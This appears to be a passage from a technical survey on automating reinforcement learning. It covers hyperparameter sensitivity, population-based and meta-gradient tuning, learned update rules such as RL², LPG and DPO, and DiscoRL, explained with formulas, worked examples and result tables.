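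Variation between random seeds makes the effect of any one setting hard to see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the results in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

A sensitivity curve plots performance against the value of one setting. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a curve that stays flat over a wide range means that a good value will be easy to choose, while large changes within a narrow range suggest trouble. Such curves become unwieldy with many settings and environments, so Adkins and colleagues proposed a single number. They first rescale all scores so that 0 is the 5th percentile of results in an environment and 1 is the 95th. Sensitivity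 is then

Φ = meanₑ [maxₕ Γ(e, h)] − maxₕ [meanₑ Γ(e, h)]

where Γ(e, h) is the rescaled score in environment e with the combination of settings h. The first term is the average score when someone tunes the settings separately for each environment. The second is the best average that one fixed combination can reach. Suppose combination A scores 1.0 and 0.2 in two environments, B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 in both. Separate tuning gives an average of 0.95, the best fixed choice is C with 0.7, and the sensitivity is 0.25.

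Adkins and colleagues tested how PPO's performance on five simulated robots depends on its settings. They varied two learning rates, λ, and the weight of a bonus for keeping the policy random. They tried five values of each, which made 625 combinations, and ran each combination 200 times per robot. Including six modified versions of PPO, the study took over 4.3 million training runs. One combination was near the top for one robot but did poorly on a second, although both robots only had to move forward. A different combination was in the top quarter for both.

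The six modifications were normalization techniques, which rescale quantities such as the advantage. Researchers often credit these techniques with making PPO easier to tune. None of the six both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three that rescale the advantage raised both the score and sensitivity, and two of them raised sensitivity by more than the score. A new technique can therefore look like a better algorithm partly because it benefits more from tuning on each task.

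Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, studied three algorithms on a wider range of tasks. They varied one setting at a time in 126 cases, and the worst value came within a standard deviation of the best in only seven. One or two settings usually mattered most, but which ones depended on the environment. For PPO, the most important setting was the learning rate on one simple control task, the clipping fraction ε on another and λ in small grid worlds. But performance changed fairly smoothly with each setting, and the settings interacted little on the tasks where the researchers checked. Both findings suggest that ordinary search methods should work.

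### Why the best value changes during training

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, which changes as its behaviour does, whereas an image classifier trains on the same pictures throughout. Early in training, the agent's value estimates are poor and it has seen little of the environment, so a low discount factor and plenty of random exploration can help. Later, these settings may stop it from planning for distant rewards or from repeating what works.

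Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, observed such changes when a program could adjust the settings. In a maze where the agent had to remember the location of a goal, the program gradually increased the number of steps over which the agent's recurrent network learned. In another environment, it lowered the learning rate as training went on. Agents trained with the settings fixed at the program's final values did worse than agents trained with the changing settings.

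### Population-based training

Their method, population-based training (PBT), tunes the settings while the agents train. It starts a few dozen agents in parallel, each with random weights and random settings. Every few million steps, it ranks the agents by their recent scores. It replaces the weights and settings of an agent in the bottom fifth with those of a random agent in the top fifth, then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2. If the better agent had a learning rate of 0.0004, the copy continues with 0.00032 or 0.00048. This repeats until training ends, and the history of the best agent's settings forms a schedule that was not designed by hand.

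The search takes about as long as one training run but uses the combined computation of all its agents. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore compared it with random search using the same number of agents. The scores below are percentages of human performance.

| Tasks | Agents | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 three-dimensional DeepMind Lab levels | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| 4 Atari games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
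| 6 StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |

Some of this gain comes from copying weights rather than from better settings. When an agent happens to discover a reward, copying its weights passes what it learned on to others. In a separate test, copying only the weights helped somewhat, but copying both the weights and the settings worked best.

PBT is also greedy. It keeps whatever scores best now, so it is prone to the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that this greediness can make networks perform worse late in training than they would with a good hand-tuned schedule.

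Small populations are another weakness. Jaderberg and colleagues got more variable and sometimes poorer results with ten agents or fewer. Each step multiplies a setting by 0.8 or 1.2, so raising it tenfold takes about 13 increases in a row. A small population that starts far from good settings may therefore not reach them before training ends.

Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020), in *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, replaced the random steps with a probabilistic model. Their method, PB2, still copies weights from better agents. It then fits a Gaussian process to all results so far, which predicts the improvement μ(x) that settings x will bring over the next interval and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. It chooses the x with the largest

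μ(x) + √β σ(x)

where β controls how much uncertainty counts in favour of a setting. With β = 1, a predicted improvement of 4 with an uncertainty of 3 beats a predicted 5 with an uncertainty of 1. The model also gives older results less weight, because the best settings change. Parker-Holder and colleagues proved that the average shortfall from the best schedule shrinks towards zero if the effects of the settings change slowly enough.

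The experiments tuned four PPO settings on simulated control tasks. ASHA, one of the rival methods, starts many agents and stops the weak ones early. Each figure is the median of the best agent's reward across ten repeats.

| Task | Agents | Random search | ASHA | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 234 | 236 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 161 | 213 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,638 | 1,819 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
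| InvertedDoublePendulum | 4 | 8,094 | 7,899 | 8,893 | 8,179 |
| BipedalWalker | 8 | 240 | 255 | 277 | 291 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 175 | 231 | 247 | 275 |

With four agents, PBT did worse than random search on three of the four tasks. When people chose a poor range of batch sizes on BipedalWalker, PB2 scored 203 and PBT scored −12. Both methods still require people to choose a range, and PBT is especially sensitive to that choice.

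### Differentiating through the return

Meta-gradients make it possible to tune settings with a single agent. Xu and colleagues applied them to the discount factor γ and the bootstrapping parameter λ. The agent first makes an ordinary update on a stretch of experience τ:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η), where η = {γ, λ}

The program then evaluates the new parameters θ′ on a fresh stretch τ′, using an objective J′. By the chain rule, the effect of the settings on that objective is

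∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη)

The settings enter the update through the bootstrapped return g:

gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + γλgₜ₊₁

Here r is the reward and v(s) is the agent's value estimate for state s. Differentiating with the value estimates held fixed gives

∂gₜ/∂γ = (1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λgₜ₊₁ + γλ ∂gₜ₊₁/∂γ

∂gₜ/∂λ = γ(gₜ₊₁ − v(sₜ₊₁)) + γλ ∂gₜ₊₁/∂λ

and the program works backwards from the end of the stretch to calculate both.

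Suppose λ = 0, the reward is 1, the next state's value is 10 and the current state's predicted value is 9.5. At γ = 0.90, the return is 1 + 0.90 × 10 = 10, so the advantage (return minus predicted value) is 0.5. At γ = 0.91, the return is 10.1 and the advantage is 0.6, so the update pushes the action's probability up by a fifth more. The outer loop raises γ if, judging by fresh experience, this larger push would have improved the policy, and lowers it otherwise.

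The evaluation needs a fixed discount factor, γ′, which people choose. If the agent could change γ′, it could raise its score just by redefining the return. Xu and colleagues added their method to IMPALA, an agent that gathers experience on many machines at once, and tested it on 57 Atari games. The table gives median scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Games began either from positions taken from human play or after a random number of idle moves.

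| Tuned automatically | Human starts, γ or γ′ = 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144% | 212% | 192% | 257% |
| λ | 157% | 214% | 186% | 247% |
| γ | 233% | 268% | 281% | 276% |
| γ and λ | 222% | 293% | 243% | 288% |

Automatic tuning of γ improved scores in all four columns, but so did increasing the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 by hand. With idle starts, the manual change added 65 points, and tuning both γ and λ automatically then added another 31. If the method had been compared only with the original IMPALA, it would have appeared to add 96 points. The choice of γ′ still mattered a lot even with automatic tuning of both settings. Tuning λ alone slightly lowered the scores with idle starts.

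The method also depended on a human design choice. Because γ kept changing, Xu and colleagues gave the agent's network its current value as an extra input. Without that input, the score with human starts fell from 268% to 183%, below plain IMPALA's 212%. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) describes a related fault. The agent learns values for the tuned γ, but the evaluation requires values for γ′. This mismatch biases the meta-gradient and can make learning fail completely. Adding a second value function for γ′ fixed the failure.

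On Atari, the meta-gradient included only the immediate effect of each change in γ and λ, which is the shortest possible window. Scores still rose, so short-horizon bias does not always cancel out the benefit of tuning.

### A self-tuning agent

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to all the differentiable settings in IMPALA's loss. That loss is a weighted sum of three terms, for predicting values, improving the policy and keeping it random. The outer loop tuned the three weights as well as γ and λ.

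It also tuned a setting that people had to invent first. IMPALA's experience is often slightly out of date, so it weights each action by w, the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability when the agent took it. It caps w to reduce noise, but the level of the cap is not differentiable. Zahavy and colleagues replaced the capped weight with

α min(c, w) + (1 − α)w

where c is the cap and α can vary smoothly. With c = 1, w = 3 and α = 0.8, the result is 1.4. They proved that the agent's value estimates still converge under the new rule. In effect, they redesigned part of the algorithm so that a meta-gradient could tune it.

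The full agent, STACX, has two extra sets of outputs, each with its own policy, value function and settings. These never choose actions, but training them improves the layers that all three sets share. The paper's headline figure is 21 tuned settings, but the main version has 18, six for each set. That version's median score on the 57 games was 364%, compared with 243% for IMPALA. Part of the gain came from the extra outputs, which helped even when the settings were fixed. A version with 21 tuned settings scored 353%, and one that tuned the cap c directly scored 301%.

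In separate tests, scores rose consistently as the program tuned more settings. Self-tuning also raised the mean score on simulated control tasks, from 217 to 389 when the agent received measurements such as joint positions and from 108 to 202 when it received pictures. But people had retuned the learning rate and the discount factor for these tasks, and they still chose the weights and γ′ of the outer objective, the starting values, the outer learning rate and the network.

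Two agents with other human-designed changes scored higher on Atari after the same amount of play. LASER, which also learned from a large store of past experience, reached 431%, and MuZero reached 731%. Tuning can in principle be combined with such changes, but the largest improvement here came from a different design.

### Equal budgets and new seeds

Tuning methods often look good in their developers' own tests, so Eimer and colleagues compared several under the same conditions. One was DEHB, an evolutionary method that tries many settings in short runs and gives longer runs to the promising ones. In the first tests, each method could use as much computation as ten full training runs.

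They then trained new agents with the chosen settings and new random seeds. The figures below are for PPO on Acrobot, where an agent has to swing a jointed arm up to a given height. Each figure is the number of points lost before the agent succeeds, so lower is better.

| Method | Seed used for tuning | New seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 341 |
| PB2 | 305 | 354 |
| Random search | 78 | 137 |

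DEHB did best on the seed used for tuning, but random search did far better on new seeds. Tuning on three seeds instead of one improved random search's result on new seeds to 99, but made the results of the other two methods slightly worse. On a second task, DEHB did a little better than random search on new seeds, whether tuning used one seed or three.

PB2's poor result is partly due to its output, which is a trained agent and a schedule that may have worked only because agents copied one another's weights during training. This is a problem for someone who wants settings to reuse, though it hardly matters to someone who needs one good agent. Eimer and colleagues also found that, with many settings to tune, PB2 usually changed them at most once during a run. Good settings in their sweeps tended to stay ahead throughout training, so changing settings during a run may have helped less on these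 tasks.

A harder test used three Procgen games, which generate their levels at random. The hand-tuned settings for these games came from a search of 810 runs. Each automatic method got 16 or 64 runs and was then ranked on new seeds, with ties allowed.

| Method | Average rank, 16 runs | Average rank, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hand-tuned (810 runs) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| PB2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
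| Random search | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| BGT, a newer population-based method | 3.8 | 2.7 |

DEHB matched or beat the hand-tuned settings with less than a twelfth of the runs, and it was also slightly ahead on three simulated robots. Its lead on the three games was small, because the hand-tuned settings had an average rank of 1.3, which means they tied for first on two of them. Random search did not improve with the larger budget, and on the robots it overfitted to the tuning seeds. The researchers repeated each search only three times, so the order of the weaker methods could easily change.

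Most earlier studies tested tuning methods on a single algorithm or kind of task, partly because each test takes so many training runs. *ARLBench* (2024), a benchmark by Jannis Becktepe, Eimer and colleagues, uses a small set of tasks chosen to represent a much larger set, so researchers can compare tuning methods across several algorithms with a fraction of the computation.

### What carries over to a new task

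Eimer and colleagues note that published settings typically do not transfer well to other environments or algorithms. The results for the two robots in the PPO study are consistent with this, though the combination in the top quarter for both suggests that a reasonable compromise often exists. The tuning procedure transfers better than the settings it produces. For example, Xu and colleagues chose the meta-gradient's own settings on six Atari games and used them for all 57, while γ and λ adapted separately to each game.

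This makes automatic tuning less risky than a learned optimizer or update rule. A tuner can search again on the new task, and if the result is poor, the user can go back to the default settings. But every new task needs another search, which is a serious problem for the largest models. Developers of large language models therefore often fit some settings on small models and extrapolate to the large ones.

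Automatically tuning a few hyperparameters inside a hand-designed algorithm is the best-supported case of automation in reinforcement learning. Several unrelated methods have produced gains, some at equal computation, and an independent comparison found that at least one could match careful hand-tuning with far fewer runs. The evidence for automatic search in general is much stronger than the evidence for any particular method, because random search is sometimes as good or better and the ranking of methods can change with the random seeds.

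Even so, practitioners had not yet adopted self-tuning agents or specialized tuners by 2023, according to Eimer and colleagues, who also wrote that many papers tuned only two or three settings.

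## Transfer tests: reinforcement learning rules learned on simple tasks

Unlike a hyperparameter tuner, a learned update rule usually stays fixed once meta-training ends. If it doesn't work on tasks that differ from those it was trained on, people have to repeat meta-training for each new kind of problem.

### A network whose memory does the learning

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) presented almost the same method in November 2016. The agent is a recurrent network that receives its last action and the resulting reward along with each new observation. In RL², the network keeps its memory over several episodes of one task, then starts the next task with an empty memory. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task, so training favors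 early exploration that leads to more reward later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight changes as slow learning and the memory changes as fast adaptation. After meta-training, only the memory changes, as with the coin-predicting networks.

On tasks from the family it was trained on, RL² did about as well as algorithms people had designed for those problems. In bandit tasks with 10 options and 100 choices, it collected an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method that is close to optimal here. With 50 options and 500 choices, RL² scored lower than the index, with 438.9 compared with 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's performance, which shows that the network could represent a better strategy than the outer loop had found.

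In a modest test of transfer, an agent meta-trained on mazes of 5 × 5 cells, with two episodes in each, had to find a target in new mazes. In small mazes its average path shortened from 52 steps in the first episode to 39 in the second. In mazes of 9 × 9 cells it shortened from 180 to 152, and the agent still found the target about 97% of the time. But these figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

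Wang and colleagues showed how much such an agent relies on regularities in its training tasks. In one experiment, the agent chose among 11 options, one of which gave a small reward that revealed which other option gave 5. The agent learned to try this option first, which gave up an average of 0.85 in immediate reward, and then to collect 5 on each of the four remaining turns. Standard bandit algorithms can't use such a clue.

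The same ability can hurt performance when a new task lacks the structure of the training tasks. Some agents were trained only on pairs of options whose chances of paying out added up to 100%, so a win with one option was evidence against the other. These agents did worse than others when the two chances were independent. If both options pay out 80% of the time, early wins with the first will lead such an agent to underrate the second. Agents transferred better between pairs that added up to 100%. Those trained on chances of 25% and 75% did at least as well on the harder pair of 40% and 60% as agents trained on that pair.

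Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that the agent's memory stores an estimate of which training task it is facing. Their experiments on small examples support this. If they are right, these agents fail on unfamiliar tasks for the same reason that a learner trained only on nearly fair coins would misjudge a heavily biased one.

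### Learning the loss instead of the agent

A natural remedy is to separate the learning rule from the agent, so that the outer loop can't store solutions in the agent's weights. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) used evolution strategies to learn a loss function. Each new agent started from random weights and learned by reducing that loss. The loss is a network that takes the last 512 or 1,024 steps of experience as input. To get meta-training started, they mixed it with a hand-designed loss, whose share they reduced to zero over the first 500 of 5,000 rounds.

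The clearest transfer test of the evolved loss used a simulated four-legged robot. Its goals all lay to the right during meta-training and to the left in the test. The RL² agent kept walking to the right, though more slowly. Agents trained with the evolved loss learned to reach the new goals, but the robot and the kind of task were the same as in meta-training.

The loss also failed on longer training runs. Houthooft and colleagues had evolved one version on runs of 128 updates, and agents that trained past that point got worse and eventually collapsed. The outer loop had never tested the loss on agents that were already competent. When each meta-training run instead started from a policy picked at random from earlier runs, agents kept learning for 1,536 updates.

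Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, introduced MetaGenRL, which learns a loss with far less experience. It uses a critic, a network that estimates the return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. The agent first makes one update with the learned loss L, whose meta-parameters are η:

θ′ = θ − ∇_θ L_η

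The outer loop then changes η in the direction

∇_η Q(s, π_θ′(s))

which raises the critic's estimate for the actions that the updated agent would choose. No agent has to finish training before the loss can improve. The loss network has about 15,000 parameters, compared with 384,000 for the agent and critic together, and it doesn't take in the state, so it can run on robots with different bodies and sensors.

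The table gives average returns for newly trained agents. For the Cheetah and LunarLander columns, meta-training used Cheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots. For the Hopper column, meta-training used Cheetah and LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft.

| Method | Cheetah (seen) | Hopper (unseen) | LunarLander (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 5,180 | 5 | −479 |
| Evolved Policy Gradients | −571 | 8 | −540 |
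| MetaGenRL | 2,185 | 2,363 | 18 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| DDPG/TD3 | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |

RL² had the best meta-learned result on Cheetah but scored almost nothing on Hopper. MetaGenRL beat PPO on Hopper, which is evidence of transfer between different robots, but it did much worse than PPO on LunarLander. Meta-training on four robots with twice as many agents didn't help on LunarLander, where it scored −148. Adding more tasks of the same kind evidently doesn't make up for the lack of a suitable one.

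The strongest method in every column is hand-designed. DDPG, of which TD3 is an improved version, trains a critic and moves the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. MetaGenRL trains its critic in the same way, so its outer loop relied on a hand-designed method that outperformed the learned loss. The learned loss also takes the critic's value estimates as input, and when Kirsch and colleagues removed this input, new agents made no meaningful progress.

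### Learned Policy Gradient

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) was an attempt to do without the hand-designed value function too. The 30 numbers that each agent outputs for LPG form a prediction vector y and add up to 1. After every 20 steps of experience, LPG computes two things for each step: a signal π̂ for the chosen action, and a target ŷ for the vector. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

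Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − c ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and c weights the second term. If π̂ were the advantage and y encoded the value function, this would be close to an ordinary hand-designed method.

LPG's recurrent network processes the 20 steps from last to first, so a reward can influence the signals for earlier actions. A small separate network compresses the prediction vectors for the current and next states to one number each. The recurrent network doesn't receive the state itself or the identity of the action, so the same rule can train an agent on an 11 × 11 grid or on an Atari screen.

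Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments. In ten, the agent moves around a small grid and collects objects worth 1 or −1. In the other five, the agent's first action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or −1 at the end of the episode, up to 50 steps later. Meta-training ran 960 agents in parallel, computed each meta-gradient through five updates, and used about ten billion steps of experience. It took roughly 24 hours on a 16-core TPU, far less computation than VeLO required.

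If the learning rate is too high in one environment and too low in another, training in the first pushes LPG to produce smaller signals, while training in the second pushes it to produce larger ones. To avoid this conflict, Oh and colleagues used a bandit algorithm to choose the learning rate and the weight c for each environment during meta-training.

Some toy episodes last 2,000 steps, but LPG processes only 20 at a time. It can take later rewards into account only if y carries information about them, which is the purpose of bootstrapping. To test whether LPG had learned to bootstrap, Oh and colleagues fixed an agent's policy and let LPG update only y. Some of the 30 numbers in y grew large near rewarding objects, and these large values then spread to neighbouring squares, much as a value function's would. A small network could calculate the true values from y almost as accurately as from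 a conventional value function. It could also recover the values for lower discount factors, which a single conventional value doesn't contain. Two different random starting vectors converged to nearly the same result, although the method doesn't guarantee this.

The predictions also improved learning, since a version of LPG that received an ordinary value function and learned only π̂ did much worse. The full version beat A2C, a standard hand-designed policy gradient method, on most of the toy environments. The outer loop used A2C to estimate its meta-gradients, so a search can find a better rule than the one it uses, at least for its own training tasks.

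LPG was learned on toy grids and chains, yet agents trained with it scored above the human level on 14 of 57 Atari games. A2C did better overall, though LPG beat it on a few games. LPG agents learned slowly on Breakout and settled on a poor strategy on Yars' Revenge. The games were not all held out, because Oh and colleagues used performance on Breakout and Boxing to choose the rule and its settings. They also subtracted a hand-designed baseline from π̂, which helped slightly.

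The number of games on which the learned rule exceeded human level rose quickly as the researchers added toy environments to its training, and environments with delayed rewards helped most. The researchers saw this as a sign that a larger set might produce a general-purpose algorithm. The results fit that view, but the tests stopped at 15 environments, so they don't show where the gains would level off.

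### Evolving a readable loss

It is hard to check a neural network rule for hidden assumptions about its training tasks. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for short formulas instead. They represented each loss function as a graph of up to 20 operations, such as addition, maximum and the application of a neural network. An evolutionary search kept a population of 300 graphs and changed them by replacing one operation at a time. The researchers first tested each new graph on CartPole, the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, and did no further training with those that failed. The search evaluated about 20,000 graphs in three days on 300 processors.

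When the search started from random graphs and used CartPole and LunarLander, it rediscovered the loss of DQN. With δ as the error of the agent's estimate, this is

δ = Q(s, a) − Y, where Y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) and L = δ²

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. When the search used only CartPole, it found the same formula without the discount factor γ, which wasn't necessary for that task. This omission is easy to see in a formula but would be much harder to notice in a network's weights.

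Starting from DQN raised the final score on the training tasks by 40% and led to new variants. The simplest is DQNReg:

L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

The extra term pushes every estimate down. DQN tends to overestimate, because the maximum of several noisy estimates is usually too high. For a fixed target Y, the new loss is lowest where 2δ + 0.1 = 0, so the estimate settles 0.05 below the target. If the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, this has the same effect as subtracting 0.05 from every reward. Over a long task with γ = 0.99, the reductions add up to 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. In tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, this reduction at each step favours finishing quickly, which may explain part of the loss's success in small grid worlds. Because the reduction is fixed, the constant 0.1 suits some sizes of reward better than others.

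A second discovery, DQNClipped, pushes estimates down only under certain conditions:

L = max[Q, δ² + Y] + max[δ, γ(max Q(s′, a′))²]

When the estimate exceeds the target by less than 1, the first maximum selects Q and pushes it down at a constant rate. Otherwise it selects the usual squared error. The second maximum pushes Q down further when the error is large compared with the square of the next state's value. In the training runs Co-Reyes and colleagues analysed, the formula acted like ordinary DQN about 95% of the time, with more downward pressure early on, when overestimation is worst.

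DQNReg matched or beat DQN and an improved version, double DQN, on nearly all of the control tasks and grid worlds, most of which the search had not used. It also transferred to Atari, scoring 65,516 on Road Runner, compared with 44,127 for the best baseline. But Co-Reyes and colleagues took the baseline scores from other papers, so differences in training could explain some of the gap. They also tested only four Atari games, which is too few to rank the algorithms in general.

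### Learning only PPO's penalty

Learned Policy Optimization (LPO), which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), leaves the outer loop much less to learn. It builds on a theory called mirror learning, in which each update maximizes the average of

rA − f(r, A)

Here r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A is the action's advantage. The drift function f penalizes changes to the policy, and PPO's clipping is one example. The penalty must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero at r = 1, where the policy hasn't changed.

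In theory, these conditions prevent an update from making the policy worse. Keeping the old policy gives an objective of 0, so the best new policy scores at least 0 in every state. Since the penalty can't be negative, the new policy's average advantage must also be at least 0, which means its return can't be lower than before. The proof assumes exact advantages and a perfect maximization at each update. Real agents take a few noisy gradient steps, so the conditions rule out some bad penalties but don't guarantee that training will succeed.

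Lu and colleagues used evolution strategies to learn f as a small network that satisfied the conditions. They then studied its shape and wrote a formula with the same main features, Discovered Policy Optimization (DPO):

f = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) if A ≥ 0

f = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r / 0.6)) if A < 0

The tanh function is almost linear near zero and levels off further out, so the penalty is tiny for small changes and grows for large ones. DPO lets the policy move further than PPO does, whether an action's probability is rising or falling. For an action with advantage 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 stops raising the probability once r passes 1.2, whereas DPO still pushes it up with 94% of full strength at r = 1.5 and 42% at r = 3. For an action with advantage −1, PPO stops lowering the probability at r = 0.8. DPO's downward push weakens to 59% at r = 0.7, and below about r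 = 0.56 it reverses and raises the probability again.

Lu and colleagues reported that LPO and DPO both outperformed PPO on simulated robots, including in settings that the search hadn't used. DPO is easy to adopt because it changes only a few lines of a PPO program. As with RandAugment, people replaced the search result with a short formula, though here they derived the formula by studying that result.

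### Better training tasks and more information

In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Matthew Jackson and colleagues (2023) changed how LPG's outer loop chose its tasks. Their method, GROOVE, generates grid worlds and trains one agent on each with LPG and another with A2C. It measures how far the LPG agent falls short of the A2C agent and returns more often to the levels where the gap is large. This avoids impossible levels, where A2C fails too and there is no gap, whereas choosing the levels with the lowest scores would fill meta-training with them. LPG transferred better to Atari after learning from these levels than from randomly generated ones. People still wrote the generator, and the method relies on A2C, a hand-designed algorithm, to identify which levels LPG should be able to learn.

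A year later, Jackson and colleagues addressed the problem of run length in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) by giving LPG and LPO information about how long training would last and how much of it had passed. A rule with this information can encourage exploration early and concentrate on reliable actions towards the end. The new versions performed better on run lengths that weren't used in meta-training. But evolution strategies found rules that changed much over time, and meta-gradients didn't. This is consistent with short-horizon bias, because the benefits of exploration often appear long after a short window has ended.

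*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie et al., 2024) introduced OPEN, which keeps PPO's loss but learns the optimizer. OPEN can also add random noise to its updates to make the agent explore. After meta-training on one environment or a small set, it matched or beat standard optimizers, and it also worked on other environments and agent architectures. Meta-training determined how OPEN combines its inputs, such as a measure of dormant neurons, but researchers had already identified which inputs were likely to matter.

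General update rules can therefore be learned, and some work on tasks very different from those they were trained on. How far they transfer seems to depend mainly on the variety of the training tasks and on what people build into the rule. RL², which has almost no built-in structure, failed on unfamiliar robots, while LPG, which doesn't receive the state as input, transferred to Atari. This comparison isn't controlled, because the methods also differ in their tasks and computation. None of these studies showed a learned rule beating the best hand-designed algorithms across a broad benchmark that wasn't used to discover it. The closest to such a test was LPG's, in which it performed worse than A2C, but it had learned from only 15 toy environments. Its successor, DiscoRL, used much more computation and far more complex tasks.

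## A large experiment: DiscoRL against the best hand-designed rules

DiscoRL repeats the basic experiment behind Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) with about 170 times as much computation, and with full video games in place of toy grids and chains. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* in 2025 as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their outer loop produced one update rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, from 103 environments. Disco57 scored higher on Atari than any published hand-designed rule and also did well on games the outer loop had never used. This is the strongest evidence so far for learned update rules, but people designed much of the system around the rule, and few researchers outside the team have tested it.

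### What the agent predicts

The agent's network takes in an observation, such as a game screen, and has five outputs.

| Output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π(s) | Policy: the probability of each action in state s |
| y(s) | Free prediction about the state |
| z(s, a) | Free prediction about taking action a in that state |
| q(s, a) | Action value: the expected return after action a |
| p(s, a) | Auxiliary policy prediction: what the policy will be one step after action a |

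Like LPG's vector of 30 numbers, y and z have no specified meaning. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), an independent study of the Disco103 rule, reports that they have 600 dimensions in the released version. Having both y and z lets the outer loop find predictions about a situation in general and about the results of a particular action.

People chose the meanings of q and p. LPG worked without a hand-designed value function, so its successor, DiscoRL, contains more human knowledge in this respect.

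### From predictions to an update

The update rule is a neural network, the meta-network. For each short stretch of experience, it receives the agent's outputs, the rewards and the ends of episodes, and processes them from last to first. It then outputs a target for each of π, y and z. The agent changes its parameters θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = E[D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux]

The hats mark the targets. D is the KL divergence, and the program converts y and z into probabilities before applying it. The last term, L_aux, pulls q and p towards targets computed from hand-written formulas.

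Suppose the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the meta-network sets a target of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The policy's part of the loss is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.085.

Its gradient pushes the score behind each probability by the target probability minus the current one, which is +0.2 for the first action and −0.1 for each of the others. DiscoRL sets a target for every action, whereas LPG gave a signal only for the action the agent had taken.

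Oh and colleagues chose targets because they allow more kinds of update than a learned loss like MetaGenRL's. Targets can reproduce the updates of any loss if each target lies a small step down the loss's slope, but they can also produce updates that no loss can. For example, suppose the targets push an output u up in proportion to another output v, and push v down in proportion to u. Very small steps of this kind move the pair in a circle. No loss can produce that motion, because it would have to fall at every step and yet return to its starting value. This extra freedom only helps if the larger space contains good rules and the outer loop can find them.

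The meta-network also has a second recurrent part that keeps its memory across updates throughout an agent's lifetime, so the same rule can produce different updates early and late in training. As with LPG, the rule never receives the observation itself, so it works with any kind of observation. It also works with any number of discrete actions because it processes every action with the same weights.

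### A meta-gradient through 20 updates

The outer loop trained a population of agents in parallel, 128 for Disco57 and 206 for Disco103. Each agent had its own copy of an environment, but they all learned with the same meta-network, which started with random weights η. The outer loop changed these weights in the direction

∇_η J(η) ≈ E[(∇_η θ)(∇_θ J(θ))]

where J is the agent's expected return. The second factor is the effect of the agent's parameters on its return. Oh and colleagues estimated it with a standard actor-critic method, using a separate value function that only the outer loop needed. The first factor is the effect of the rule on the agent's parameters. To calculate it, the program differentiates back through the agent's last 20 updates, after which the window slides forward.

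An example shows why the window's length matters. Suppose a rule has one meta-parameter η, which is the target for one agent parameter θ, and each update moves θ a tenth of the way to the target. Raising η by 1 raises θ by only 0.1 after one update. Each further update keeps 90% of the earlier effect and adds another 0.1, so after 20 updates the total is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. A meta-gradient through one update would miss most of the rule's influence here.

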